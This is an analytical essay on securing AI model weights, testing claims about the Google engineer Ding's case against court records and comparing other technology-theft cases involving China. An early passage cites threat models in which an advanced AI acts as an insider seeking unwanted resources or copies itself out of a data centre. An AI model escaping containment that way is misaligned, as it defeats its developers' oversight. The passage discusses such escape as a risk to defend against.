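People who worry mainly about China want model weights secured because a theft would give away the American lead in AI, along with the military and economic power it brings. Those who fear that AI itself could cause a catastrophe support many of the same measures for different reasons.

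One reason given for securing labs is that theft undoes a developer's safety work. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they monitor for misuse. As Thiergart points out, a thief can remove the safety training, and the developer no longer controls who uses the model or for what. Aschenbrenner adds that China is not the only possible thief. If a future model could design new weapons of mass destruction, its weights would be as useful to a terrorist group or a small rogue state as to China.

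Theft could also leave too little time for safety research. Aschenbrenner worries most about China stealing a model that can do AI research by itself, just before such models start improving AI very quickly. China could then use the stolen model to develop its successors, and both countries would have to race. He argues that the United States could stop for, say, six months to check that its systems were safe if it led by one or two years, but not if it led by only one or two months.

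The scenario depends partly on what Chinese leaders want. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow who testified at the same hearing as Mahmood, said that Chinese policymakers aimed to put AI to use rather than to achieve AGI. If so, they have less reason to mount an all-out operation against the labs, at least for now. Aschenbrenner might agree about the present, but he expects their goals to change as AI improves.

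The last reason to secure labs is that measures that stop people from copying a model out of a data centre also make it harder for the model to copy itself out. Thiergart wants labs to treat advanced AI as a new type of insider threat, one that may seek control of resources its developers don't want it to have. She does not think any system could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely, but believes strong containment could give people time to find better solutions. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on models that labs use internally, warns that poor security exposes a company both to outside thieves and to its own model. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow and colleagues name hostile states and loss of control as the two kinds of threat that governments must assess.

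People whose main fear is losing control of AI would have reason to want strict security even if no Chinese engineer had ever stolen anything. The espionage cases still help them make their argument, because a theft that has already happened is easier to explain to a legislator than a model that might escape.

The agreement is also narrower than it looks. Mahmood wants security to serve what he calls the President's mandate for AI dominance, which implies going faster. Aschenbrenner also wants to win the race, but would use part of the lead to work on safety. Someone who thinks the race itself is the danger could support securing the model weights and still oppose the rest of either programme.

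Thiergart argues that if China catches up without stealing anything, sabotage becomes the larger danger. Once AI does much of the work of AI research, a developer might fall behind permanently if an enemy quietly damaged its model or training data, and two evenly matched rivals would have the strongest motive to try this. This is a reason for security even if every premise about theft is false, but it rests on a forecast, and cases like Ding's provide no evidence for or against it.

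### How accurately they describe Ding

Aschenbrenner's phrase "key AI code" does not match the indictment. The trade secrets it lists include instruction sets, specifications and design documents for Google's chips and for the software that manages them. A design document explains how a program works, but it isn't the program. The error may come from the Department of Justice's wording. The indictment says Ding copied data from "the Google source files", which is easy to read as source code. The phrase seems to mean only the files he copied from, which were largely pages on Google's internal network.

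Ding's case shows that an employee could take confidential AI material out of Google. But Ding took documents about data centres, and Aschenbrenner is most afraid of losing new training methods.

Aschenbrenner's footnote on method is more accurate. He quotes the indictment to show that Ding needed only to paste material into Apple Notes and export it as PDF files, and he notes that this worked at the company with probably the best security of any AI lab. Testimony at the trial later supported his account. He was also right that Ding's own carelessness gave him away, though a company with three employees doesn't fit the footnote's description of "prominent startups".

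Thiergart told her audience that a Chinese engineer had taken more than 500 documents "relating to classified chip design" from Google. The number comes from the first indictment, and prosecutors had raised it to more than 1,000 three months before her talk. The engineer, Ding, also took documents on subjects other than chip design.

"Classified" is the more serious mistake. The word normally means that a government has restricted information to people with a clearance. Ding's documents were confidential in the ordinary business sense. His lawyers said that much of Google's staff could open many of them and that some carried no confidentiality notice, according to Bloomberg Government. Calling them classified suggests that an insider got past the kind of protection that Thiergart wants labs to adopt, when some of the documents had little protection.

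Mahmood made the most consequential error when he testified that Ding's thefts "were sparked by an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers", citing the Department of Justice's announcement of the verdict. He correctly reported the verdict as it stood in April 2026 and accurately quoted a Zhisuan document about replicating Google's platform.

Neither the announcement nor the indictment's account of Ding's dealings in China mentions intelligence officers. The announcement describes only his dealings with start-ups and investors, his talent plan application and his wish to help two state-controlled entities. In The Wire China's account of the trial, the contacts that led up to the first uploads were with a recruiter and the chairman of Rongshu. Rongshu had recently received money from the payments company Ant Group, which is ordinary for a technology start-up.

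Prosecutors also had a strong reason to tell the jury about such an encounter if they could prove it. They lost the espionage counts because they could not show that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government when he copied the files, and a meeting with its intelligence officers shortly beforehand would have been their best evidence of that intent. Governments sometimes keep intelligence out of a trial to protect its source, so the public record cannot rule out a secret contact. But the public document Mahmood cited does not support his claim.

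Without the intelligence officers, the case doesn't support much of what Mahmood concludes from it. He told the committee that Ding's theft "demonstrates that Chinese operatives using lab insiders" is already a serious risk. The record contains no operative, only a recruiter, a chairman looking for a chief technology officer, and an engineer who wanted to run his own company. Mahmood also uses Ding to illustrate the theft of AI trade secrets, which he defines as things like model architectures and training methods, but Ding's documents were about the machines and software that models run on.

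Other accounts made smaller errors. *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, said that Ding stole "on behalf of the Chinese government". An FBI official had used almost the same words in the Justice Department's announcement. But even before the acquittal, the claim went beyond the verdict, because a conviction under § 1831 does not mean that a government asked for the theft.

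Macias's article opens by attributing to Lyons the claim that Ding "went on to use the technology to build a company". Ding did start a company, but the judge later found that he never used the documents to build a product. The article does not quote Lyons on this point, so the mistake may not be his.

### After the acquittal

Most of these statements predate August 2026, and Mahmood and FDD could not have been expected to foresee that a judge would overturn a jury's verdict. None of the advocates seems to have publicly revised an account of Ding since then. The copy of Mahmood's testimony on the House committee Democrats' website still contains the sentence about intelligence officers. The Justice Department's announcement, marked as last updated on 30 January 2026, does not mention the acquittal.

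News reports adjusted to the ruling faster. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) described a theft to benefit two Chinese companies. The Next Web judged that the ruling had removed "precisely the part that made it geopolitical" and left a serious but ordinary theft case.

Advocates who accept the ruling need other evidence for the premise about the Chinese state, and some had already been using it. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk on the Effective Altruism Forum, begins with China's theft of secrets about the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property alone cost more than $50 billion. The researcher Andrew Lohn reminded a US congressional commission of two hacking campaigns, Titan Rain against the government and defence contractors, and Operation Aurora against technology companies in 2009. Lohn (2026)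 also argued that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited until recently but were growing. Mahmood mentions Chinese hackers who sent deceptive emails to OpenAI's staff. Unlike Ding's case, these involve hackers working for a state or suspected of it, but the F-35 theft and the two older campaigns did not involve frontier AI, and the emails were only an attempt.

The Ding case can still support an argument for lab security even if no state was behind him. The judge considered him disorganised and feeble, yet he copied files for almost a year without setting off an alarm. A trained agent with a government's help should be able to do at least as well. That reasoning is sound for documents that many employees can open. It is weaker for model weights because a lab can keep them on a few secured servers, as RAND points out in its 2026 study.

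## Theft for private gain and theft for a state

Ding's acquittal most weakened the premise that the Chinese state is behind the thefts or benefits from them. That premise is hard to test as stated, because a government can be involved in a theft to very different degrees. It may know nothing about the theft, may have promised money to anyone who brings useful technology home, or may have picked the target and paid the thief. The table runs from least involvement to most.

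| The thief | What the state does | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Wants money or a better job | Nothing | Job offers and private investors, with no approach to officials before the theft |
| Hopes to sell to the state | Nothing yet; it is a possible customer | Pitches or memos that name state bodies, dated before or during the theft |
| Seeks talent plan funding | Offers money for skills and technology without asking for a particular theft | Applications that propose to make the employer's product |
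| Works for a state-owned company | Buys or uses the secrets through a company it controls | Contracts, payments and ownership records |
| Works for an intelligence officer | Chooses the target, pays and gives instructions | Proof of the officer's identity, instructions, covert payments |

A thief's plans can change, so the date of each piece of evidence matters as much as its content. A conviction for economic espionage doesn't settle which row a case belongs in, because prosecutors have won such convictions against an intelligence officer, a supplier to a state-owned company, and engineers who wanted government money for their own companies.

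### Xu Yanjun and the Ministry of State Security

The clearest proof of state direction comes from a case about jet engines. Xu Yanjun joined the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's foreign intelligence service, in 2003 and became a deputy division director in Jiangsu province, in a bureau that handles science and technology. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described how he worked when it upheld his convictions in *United States v. Xu* (2024).

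From 2013 to 2018, Xu and his colleagues invited and paid engineers from foreign aviation companies to give talks in China. Before a visit, Xu discussed the technology with Chinese experts linked to state-owned aviation companies or to a university in Nanjing. The experts then met the guest, and afterwards judged how valuable the information was and what to ask for next. Some MSS officers also took guests to dinner while others hacked or copied the computers in the guests' hotel rooms, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*. Xu also had an employee at a French engine maker's factory in China install malware on a visiting colleague's computer.

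In March 2017, a man who claimed to run the Nanjing university's exchange office used LinkedIn to contact a GE Aviation engineer who specialised in composite fan blades. The engineer agreed to give a talk, didn't tell GE, and copied five export-controlled training files to his own computer before leaving for China. There he met Xu, who used a false name and posed as an official of a provincial science association, and he came home with $3,500.

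The FBI interviewed the engineer that November, and he agreed to cooperate. Xu then asked for design information, a list of the files on the engineer's work laptop, and the laptop itself, which the engineer was to bring to a meeting in Europe. Belgian police arrested Xu on 1 April 2018. He was carrying $7,000 in envelopes and blank memory cards. He and a colleague had four phones, and someone wiped one remotely soon after the arrest. Agents searched the others and found messages about his intelligence work.

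A jury convicted Xu in November 2021 on four counts of conspiracy and attempt, and the judge sentenced him to 20 years. (President Biden released him in November 2024 as part of a prisoner exchange with China.)

Prosecutors could show the state's role in Xu's case from his rank as an officer, his false identities, the cash, and the experts from state companies who were waiting for the results. They did not have to infer it from anything he had said about national policy. They had no evidence of this kind against Ding.

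The case also shows that an insider can serve an intelligence service without knowing it. The engineer thought he was dealing with a university and a science association. If the FBI had found only the five files, it would have seen an employee preparing a talk without permission. A trial about the insider's own intentions might never reveal that an intelligence service was involved.

### Sales to a state-owned company

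Walter Liew, a California engineer, sold DuPont's process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment, to companies in the state-owned Pangang Group. The contracts were worth about $28 million and ran from 1998 to 2011, according to the law firm Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026). Prosecutors alleged that Chinese officials had made the process a national priority in the early 1990s and enlisted Liew to get it. He was sentenced in 2014 to 15 years in prison for economic espionage.

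Prosecutors charged the buyer, the Pangang companies, in 2012 and spent more than a decade arguing over how to serve the summons and whether the companies had immunity. The trial opened on 7 July 2026, and six days later the Justice Department permanently dropped the charges without giving a reason. Another state-owned company, the chipmaker Fujian Jinhua, won an acquittal at trial, the Daily Journal reported.

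An American court sent Liew to prison for selling secrets to a Chinese state company, but no court has convicted the company of buying them. Anyone who counted only convictions of state bodies would miss the state's part in this case.

### Talent plans and Chenguang Gong

A talent plan works much like a grant competition. An expert, often one working abroad, applies with a project and may travel to China to present it. Successful applicants receive money, a post or a laboratory to carry out the project there. The Communist Party oversees the best-known plan, the Thousand Talents Program, which began in 2008. According to evidence in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Zheng* (2024), the program rewards people who do research in the United States for passing what they learn to China. Local governments also run talent plans, such as the Xuhui district plan in Shanghai that Ding applied to.

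Applying is not in itself a sign of theft. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argues that Beijing operates an "elaborate espionage ecosystem", yet accepts that the movement of talent is a legitimate and even beneficial part of innovation. But applicants have an incentive to offer something China lacks, and the easiest thing to offer may be their current employer's product. The state can then benefit from a theft it never ordered. Applicants also have every reason to write about national goals whether or not they care about them, so a patriotic sentence in an application is weak evidence of motive.

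Chenguang Gong, a dual citizen of the United States and China, applied to talent plans many times between about 2014 and 2022 while working for American technology companies. The Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison* says he proposed to develop high-performance converters like those his employer made, and stressed their use in radar and missile navigation. In 2020 he proposed image sensors for night vision, and his application video gave the model number of a sensor from a defence company he had left the year before.

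In January 2023, Gong joined a Los Angeles-area company that develops infrared sensors for detecting missile launches. Between 30 March and 26 April, the day the company dismissed him, he copied more than 3,600 files to his own storage devices. They included designs for sensors that let satellites track ballistic and hypersonic missiles. He pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft in July 2025, and a judge later sentenced him to 46 months in prison.

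Prosecutors charged Gong only with trade secret theft, not economic espionage, but they told the sentencing judge that he had a "long pattern of stealing proprietary technology" to benefit China's military. In a 2019 email, Gong wrote that going to China for the talent plans had been a risk because he worked for an American military company, and that he thought he could contribute to China's "high-end military integrated circuits".

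Gong had sought talent plan money for years, but the public evidence is much less clear about what he meant to do with the files he took in 2023. He copied about half of them after accepting a job with one of the company's main competitors, so he may have taken them for his next employer. Investigators found some of the files at his temporary home in California, and the Justice Department did not claim in its announcement that any reached China.

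Prosecutors brought espionage charges against Ding but not Gong, even though they could show that Gong wanted to help the Chinese military years before his theft. Their evidence of Ding's interest in state bodies dates from months after his uploads.

### When a founder's plans count as espionage

Xiaoqing Zheng's case is closer to Ding's. Zheng was an engineer at GE's power division, and his case is unrelated to Xu's, which involved another GE engineer with the same surname. Xiaoqing Zheng won a place in the Thousand Talents Program in 2012 and later started two companies in China to make turbine seals. He encrypted GE files, hid them inside pictures and sent them to himself. One of the pictures showed a sunrise and was attached to an email with the subject "nice view".

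Like Ding, Zheng cited national policy when seeking backing and later argued that he had meant only to help himself. The Second Circuit upheld his conviction for conspiracy to commit economic espionage. It held that a person can intend to benefit both themselves and a government, and that "a volunteer spy is just as guilty as one recruited and handled" by a foreign state. It also rejected the Ninth Circuit's narrower reading, which requires signs of a state-backed operation. That reading comes from a 1996 Senate statement, which the Second Circuit understood to concern foreign companies with no state ties.

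The court went further and said that jurors could have treated Zheng's own start-ups as arms of the state. Local officials were involved in setting up one, and both had tied their aims to national plans. In *United States v. You*, another appeals court had taken a similar view of a chemist's joint venture with a Chinese company. The chemist, who took the formulas for can coatings from Coca-Cola, had received business grants from the Chinese government, according to Justia's *United States v. You* (2023).

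The order of events explains much of the difference between Zheng and Ding. In March 2016, Zheng's business partner told him that the provincial governor would visit. That August, the partner said a provincial committee had approved their application for a 50 million investment fund. The thefts in evidence began in June 2017, so Zheng was taking GE's designs for companies that officials already supported. He sent some of the designs to his partner in China.

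Ding's case ran in the opposite order. At the time of the uploads he was dealing with private companies and investors, which puts him in the table's first row. By the autumn of 2023 he hoped to sell to the state, which moved him to the second row, and in December he applied for talent plan funding. FDD (2026) wrote that Ding had "worked with" Chinese talent programmes, but this overstates a single application made seven months after the last of those uploads. No trial evidence shows that he worked for a state-owned company or an intelligence officer.

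If Lingang Group had made its planned investment and Ding had then stolen more, his case would have looked much more like Zheng's.

### Whether a start-up's gain is the state's gain

Some people would reject the distinction between a private thief and a state one, arguing that nothing in China is private enough for it to matter. A political scientist who testified at Zheng's trial said that there was no clear boundary between the party and the state, and that the line between public and private entities was "a very blurred one". State money reaches young companies through investment funds, tax breaks and contracts. Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. If Zhisuan had built a supercomputer from Google's designs, an official could have asked for them,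 and Ding would have been in no position to refuse.

When prosecutors first charged Ding, Bill Hannas of Georgetown University, a former CIA expert, called the case both an individual's attempt to get rich and a threat to national security, according to Nover's *Chinese national charged with stealing Google's trade secrets*. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told Nover that the Chinese government's direct involvement was still unclear, and that chip and software designs sounded more like trade secrets than national security secrets.

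Opponents can answer that this argument is too broad. If a private company's gain is always the state's gain, every Chinese founder who steals from an employer commits espionage by definition, and courts need not ask what the founder intended. Congress plainly meant to keep espionage separate from theft for private gain, and Judge Chhabria required a benefit to the Chinese government, not just to China as a country. The expert at Zheng's trial also said the government would very likely want to watch "relatively large" companies in science and technology, but Zhisuan had three employees.

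Lawyers also dispute whether Article 7 applies outside China. Its text has no territorial limit, and the law lets intelligence agencies operate abroad. But Chinese lawyers for the telecoms company Huawei told the US regulator in 2018 that the law did not bind Huawei's foreign subsidiaries. Critics replied that the written law hardly mattered, since no Chinese company could count on a court to protect it if it refused the party.

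The critics are probably right about a company in Shanghai. An engineer in California is a harder case, because the pressure would have to come through family or plans to return, and the law's wording adds little to that pressure. Where Article 7 applies, it imposes a duty to help when asked. This makes the state more likely to be able to obtain a secret once a Chinese company has it, which supports the claim that the state profits from private theft. It is not evidence that anyone in the government asked for a theft or knew of one.

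If every theft by a Chinese founder counts as a state theft by definition, Ding's case cannot be evidence for the premise, because no facts about Ding could have counted against it. A lab deciding how to defend itself also still needs to know whether it faces an engineer with a start-up or an organisation like Xu's, which will try someone else when the first recruit fails.

### Criminal proof and intelligence assessment

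Prosecutors in Ding's case had to prove beyond reasonable doubt what he intended on particular dates. An intelligence analyst would ask whether the state was probably involved in any way, and could use intercepted messages or informants that a government would never reveal at a trial. US intelligence agencies' writing standards allow analysts to call something "likely" at a probability of 55%, which is far too low for a conviction.

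Zheng's case illustrates the gap between them. The FBI first noticed him in November 2017 because he had given a talk that summer at a university in Nanjing. Xu's circle had used the same university to invite the GE Aviation engineer only weeks before. An analyst would want to follow that up, but it could be a coincidence, since the university specialises in aeronautics and the appeals court's account of the evidence against Zheng includes no intelligence officer.

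How much a failed prosecution should lower confidence that a state was behind a theft depends on how likely prosecutors were to prove it if it was true. As an example with invented figures, suppose someone starts out 30% confident, and prosecutors would prove state involvement in 40% of the cases where it existed and wrongly seem to prove it in 5% of the cases where it didn't. After a failed prosecution, confidence should fall to about 21%. If prosecutors would have succeeded in 80% of the true cases, it should fall to about 8%.

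Ding's acquittal is somewhere in between. Prosecutors had his messages to the recruiter, his slides and his company's internal memos, so they had a fair chance of finding any deal with officials that was discussed in them. The ruling is also more informative than an ordinary acquittal, because a judge must interpret the evidence in the prosecution's favour before overturning a guilty verdict. But the trial was about what Ding intended. If an official had quietly encouraged Rongshu to recruit Google engineers, Ding might never have known, and the jury would have had no reason to hear about it.

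Still, advocates used the verdict because it seemed to establish the state connection to the highest standard of proof. They can't replace the verdict with the fact that nobody has disproved the connection, because nobody can disprove a secret state connection in any theft, including one for an American competitor.

They are left with an argument by analogy. Xu's case proves that Chinese intelligence has run operations to steal technology in a field the government had made a priority, and Liew's conviction shows that a state-owned company bought stolen secrets. The "Made in China 2025" plan covered both aerospace and artificial intelligence. It is reasonable to expect the same methods at AI companies, and Ding's case gives someone who already expected them little reason to stop. But his conviction, the first for economic espionage involving AI, no longer stands.

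## Earlier cases in self-driving cars and memory chips

Years before Google caught Ding, engineers were leaving for Chinese companies with their employers' secrets. The best-documented cases come from self-driving cars, which run on AI, and memory chips, which AI computers need in large numbers. Ding never built anything with Google's documents, but some of these earlier thefts happened long enough ago that we can see what the receiving companies did with the material.

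### Apple and Tesla

Xiaolang Zhang worked on Apple's secret car project. He visited China while on parental leave in 2018 and resigned that April, saying he needed to be near his sick mother there, according to JURIST's *Former Apple engineer pleads guilty to stealing self-driving car trade secrets* (2022). He also had a job waiting at Xpeng, a Chinese electric carmaker. *Engineer admits stealing Apple Car trade secrets before trying to flee* (Hearing, 2022) reported that he had moved 24 gigabytes of data to his wife's computer and that cameras had recorded him taking hardware. Agents arrested him as he tried to leave for China.

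In August 2022 Zhang pleaded guilty to a much narrower crime, one count of trade secret theft. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Trade Secrets Theft* (2024) describes the material as a 25-page document with drawings of a circuit board for part of a self-driving car. Prosecutors asked for a year in prison. In February 2024 the judge sentenced him to 120 days and three years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay $146,984 in restitution, according to MacDailyNews' *Former Apple engineer who stole Project Titan trade secrets sentenced* (2024). The judge also recommended that Zhang be allowed to teach mathematics while serving his time.

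Prosecutors charged a second Apple engineer, Jizhong Chen, in January 2019. Laursen (2019), in *Apple Engineer Accused of Stealing Autonomous Car Secrets*, reported that the files he allegedly took included manuals and schematics. More than three years later, Chen still had no trial date, according to Hearing.

Weibao Wang allegedly took far more. In November 2017 he accepted a job at the American subsidiary of a Chinese company that was also developing self-driving cars, but he waited more than four and a half months before telling Apple, according to Just Auto's *Ex-Apple employee accused of stealing self-driving tech secrets*. About 2,700 people at Apple had access to the project's sensitive data. In May 2018, a month after he left, Apple found from its access logs that he had opened large amounts of this data shortly before his departure. Agents who searched his home in June found the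 project's entire source code. He told them he had no travel plans, but just before midnight he flew to China on a one-way ticket, according to Foley & Lardner's *USA v. Wang* (2023). Prosecutors announced six charges in 2023, when he was still in China.

Tesla brought a civil suit against its engineer Guangzhi Cao, who had uploaded more than 300,000 files and directories to his personal iCloud account, including the source code of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. In January 2019 he joined XMotors, Xpeng's American arm. Tesla also alleged that he deleted 120,000 files from his work computer and cleared his browser history, according to Benzinga's *Tesla resuelve demanda contra un exempleado por código de Autopilot* (2021). Cao admitted copying the code. He settled in April 2021 with an apology and a token payment, Ren reported in the South China Morning Post.

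Neither case ended in a finding against Xpeng, and the company was not a party to Tesla's suit. It looks suspicious that Zhang and Cao had both accepted jobs there, but a carmaker that recruits heavily from a few leading companies will sometimes hire people who have copied files.

### Micron, UMC and Fujian Jinhua

DRAM is the working memory of computers and phones. By 2016 only three large companies still made it: Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. *China's CXMT Stole Samsung's Semiconductor Technology* (Son, Lee and Kim, 2026) reports that an employee of Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary copied about 900 confidential files to a USB drive and a personal cloud account just before resigning. Micron's secrets then went to the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC, which tried to use them in a joint project with Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company.

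The Justice Department indicted both companies in 2018 under its China Initiative, a now-ended campaign against economic espionage. UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020, paid a $60 million fine and agreed to cooperate with the investigation. Jinhua went to trial without a jury. In February 2024 Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted it of economic espionage and conspiracy, according to Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024).

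Chesney's one-page order gives no real reasons, so outsiders can't tell where the prosecution failed. Prosecutors should have found it easier to prove a foreign beneficiary than in Ding's case, because the Chinese state owned the defendant, Jinhua. They may instead have failed to prove that Jinhua knew where UMC's designs came from.

In 2019, before there was a verdict, President Trump told the United Nations that a Chinese state company had allegedly stolen designs worth up to $8.7 billion to advance Beijing's five-year plan. The US government had also blacklisted Jinhua, which stopped American firms from selling it components, software or technology.

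### Samsung's recipe and CXMT

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is now China's largest DRAM maker. The entrepreneur Zhu Yiming and the city government of Hefei launched it in 2016, and South Korean prosecutors say it got its start from a Samsung recipe.

A process recipe plan lists every step in making a chip, in order, with the machine and settings each step needs. The plan for Samsung's 18-nanometre DRAM has about 600 steps. Samsung was the first company to develop the process, which took five years and 1.6 trillion won (about $1.1 billion). Chae's *100% 삼성 것* ("100% Samsung's", 2026) reports that in September 2016 a Samsung engineer surnamed Park copied the essential information by hand into 12 pages of a notebook and left for CXMT. Son and colleagues also give 12 pages, but IBTimes UK's *Samsung Execs Charged in Massive 10nm DRAM Trillion-Won Leak to China* mentions hundreds.

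Much of the story comes from Jeon, another former Samsung employee, who worked there for 28 years and then bought equipment for CXMT. He testified that CXMT had no basic laboratory at the start and never planned to do its own research, according to TechSpot's August 2026 article *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology*. In a written statement, he said CXMT's chief executive had pressed the former Samsung engineers to bring the recipe. Executives used the code name "Yellow Mountain" for Samsung, and some Korean recruits were listed as employees of a fertiliser company that CXMT had set up.

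Jeon denied everything at his first trial and confessed only on appeal, when remorse could shorten his sentence. He also worked on investment costs, not on the process, and he inferred where the recipe came from. In 2018 CXMT spent 1.5 trillion won ordering all the machines for a production line at once. Jeon said that no company would take that risk without a recipe certain to work, and that he was therefore "100%" sure the recipe was Samsung's. Most of his co-defendants say that they didn't know of any stolen recipe and that the Korean engineers built the process from their combined experience and memory.

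The physical evidence is stronger. In 2022 investigators were looking into a different leak, of drawings for chipmaking machines from Samsung's partner Eugene Technology. They seized a server and found a presentation on it with photographs of Samsung's 18-nanometre recipe. The leak involved Kim, a former Samsung manager who had run CXMT's first development team. Park, by then in China, complained to Jeon that Kim had taken photographs after being told not to. Park then disappeared and is believed to be hiding in China. Interpol has issued a notice for his arrest.

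A court sentenced Kim to seven years in prison in February 2025, although prosecutors had asked for 20, according to DIGITIMES's *Ex-Samsung executive sentenced for alleged 18nm DRAM tech leak to CXMT*. An appeals court cut this to six. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ordered a retrial, holding that accomplices commit a separate crime each time they pass secrets to each other, as Financial News' *Is Stealing Technology the End of It?* (2026) explains. The retrial court sentenced him to six years and four months in April, according to Miami Herald's *Ex-Samsung manager gets 6 years, 4 months in chip leak case*.

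Jeon got seven years that same month. The trial judges called for severe punishment because the leak had harmed the whole country, but they doubted that Samsung had paid its staff enough for keeping its secrets and counted this in his favour. An appeals court reduced the sentence to five years in October (Lee, 2026, *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고*). Prosecutors had indicted ten people in all by December 2025 (Reuters, 2025, *S. Korea Charges 10 with Leaking DRAM Technology to China's CXMT*), and most were still contesting the charges in September 2026.

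One of those defendants also allegedly gave SK Hynix technology to CXMT. In a separate case unrelated to CXMT, an employee at SK Hynix's office in China printed or photographed documents from the company's internal server, according to Evertiq's *Former SK hynix employee jailed for leaking information to Chinese firm* (2026). The documents concerned image sensors, the chips that capture pictures in cameras. The employee leaked the material while looking for work at Chinese companies, including Huawei's chip unit, HiSilicon. In August 2026, the Seoul High Court upheld an 18-month sentence (Wang, 2026, *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets*).

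### What the cases have in common

| Case | Material | Receiver or new employer | Latest known outcome | Proven state involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaolang Zhang, Apple | 25-page circuit board document | Xpeng (job offer) | Guilty plea in 2022; 120 days in prison | None |
| Jizhong Chen, Apple | Manuals and schematics (alleged) | No court finding | No trial date as of August 2022 | None |
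| Weibao Wang, Apple | The car project's entire source code (alleged) | US subsidiary of an unnamed Chinese company | Charged in 2023 while in China | None |
| Guangzhi Cao, Tesla | Autopilot source code | Xpeng's US arm (new job) | Civil settlement in 2021 | None |
| Micron | About 900 files on DRAM | UMC, in a project with Fujian Jinhua | UMC fined $60 million in 2020; Jinhua acquitted in 2024 | None; Jinhua is state-owned, but the judge acquitted it |
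| Samsung | Recipe for 18-nanometre DRAM | CXMT | Kim: six years and four months; Jeon: five years; Park at large; other defendants contesting charges | No reported finding that officials ordered it; state funds own over 30% of CXMT |
| SK Hynix | Image sensor documents | Chinese companies, including HiSilicon | 18 months, upheld in August 2026 | None |

Most of these people had accepted a job at a competitor or were looking for one, and several copied a great deal in their last weeks on the job. Apple discovered Weibao Wang's copying when it checked its records after he left. Ding, by contrast, stayed at Google for 19 months after his first upload.

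The Samsung theft fits only part of the pattern. Park copied very little and did it on paper, so there was no download for Samsung's security staff to find. Investigators found the recipe about six years later, and only because they were looking for something else. By then CXMT had ordered its machines and built its production line.

American sentences have been short. Zhang served a third of the time prosecutors wanted, and Ding's sentence of just under a year is in the same range. South Korean courts punish leaks of "national core technology" more heavily, but the rewards for leaking are also large. Jeon received about 2.9 billion won ($1.96 million) from CXMT over six years, according to Profit's *Former Samsung Electronics researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026). Son and colleagues doubt that seven years in prison is enough to deter anyone offered that much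 money. They want courts to be able to ban the use of leaked technology before prosecutors bring charges, though a Korean order would be hard to enforce at a factory in Hefei.

None of the seven cases has produced a reported finding that a Chinese official ordered a theft. But the CXMT case is better evidence than the Ding case that the Chinese state profits from stolen technology, because state money built CXMT. It is less clear whether CXMT is a state company. The company states in its prospectus that nobody controls it, but state funds together hold more than 30%. In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis suspect that CXMT arranged its ownership with export controls and foreign investors in mind.

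### What the secrets did for their receivers

Tesla's lawsuit led to a direct test of whether stolen material had ended up in a competitor's product. A neutral examiner compared Tesla's source code with Xpeng's and found no Tesla technology in Xpeng's driver-assistance system, according to InsideEVs' *Comparison Of Source Codes Proves Xpeng Didn't Use Tesla IP*. Tesla then moved to settle. The title slightly overstates the result, because comparing source code can reveal copied code but not an idea that an engineer remembers and rewrites. Still, Tesla didn't find its code at Xpeng despite having a strong incentive to do so.

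None of the four car cases produced evidence that a Chinese carmaker used stolen material to catch up with competitors. In the Apple cases, agents stopped Zhang as he was leaving the country, and the indictment of Weibao Wang does not name his new employer, so outsiders cannot trace what that company did with any code he brought.

Jinhua didn't become a serious competitor to Micron either. The world's four largest DRAM makers are now Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and CXMT. But we can't know how far Jinhua would have got with Micron's secrets if the American blacklist hadn't restricted its purchases of American technology.

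CXMT did gain ground. Its share of the DRAM market rose from 1% in 2022 to 7.6% in early 2026, according to figures Son and colleagues cite from the research firm Omdia. Jeon said that CXMT's own first recipe was poor. After Park arrived, the company quickly completed a 615-step plan and then hardly changed the order of the steps. If that is right, Samsung's recipe spared CXMT much trial and error.

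The recipe was not enough by itself, though. CXMT had it from 2016 but did not mass-produce 18-nanometre DRAM until 2023, by Chae's dates. Samsung had needed only five years to develop the process in the first place. (The comparison is a little unfair to CXMT, which also had to build its first factory.)

Wang, Xie and Patel attribute most of CXMT's rise to other causes. It licensed the patents of Qimonda, a German DRAM maker that went bankrupt in 2009, and its leaders said it had also obtained 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents. These gave it the basic design of its memory cells, the structures that each store one bit. It then hired Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had spent 24 years at Qimonda and its parent companies. He could tell CXMT's engineers what patents and documents don't record, such as which of Qimonda's design choices to keep and how to get a cell that worked in a laboratory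 into mass production.

Hefei's investment funds paid for CXMT's years of learning. They put up about 80% of the first phase, 14.4 billion of 18 billion yuan, and kept investing while the company lost money. CXMT made its first annual profit in 2025 and still had accumulated losses of about 36.65 billion yuan. Wang and colleagues published this account in June 2026, before Jeon's testimony in August, and mention the Korean charges only briefly, so they may understate how much Samsung's recipe helped. But even with that recipe, a private investor would probably have given up on CXMT long before 2025.

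The Korean cases also suggest that stolen documents are harder to use without people who understand them. Prosecutors say CXMT paid three former Samsung employees 1.5 billion to 3 billion won over four to six years, three to five times what Samsung had paid them. Some of that may have been a reward for secrets, but CXMT would have had little reason to keep them so long if it had needed only a notebook. When Kim's group shared Eugene Technology's drawings, members had to explain parts that others did not fully understand.

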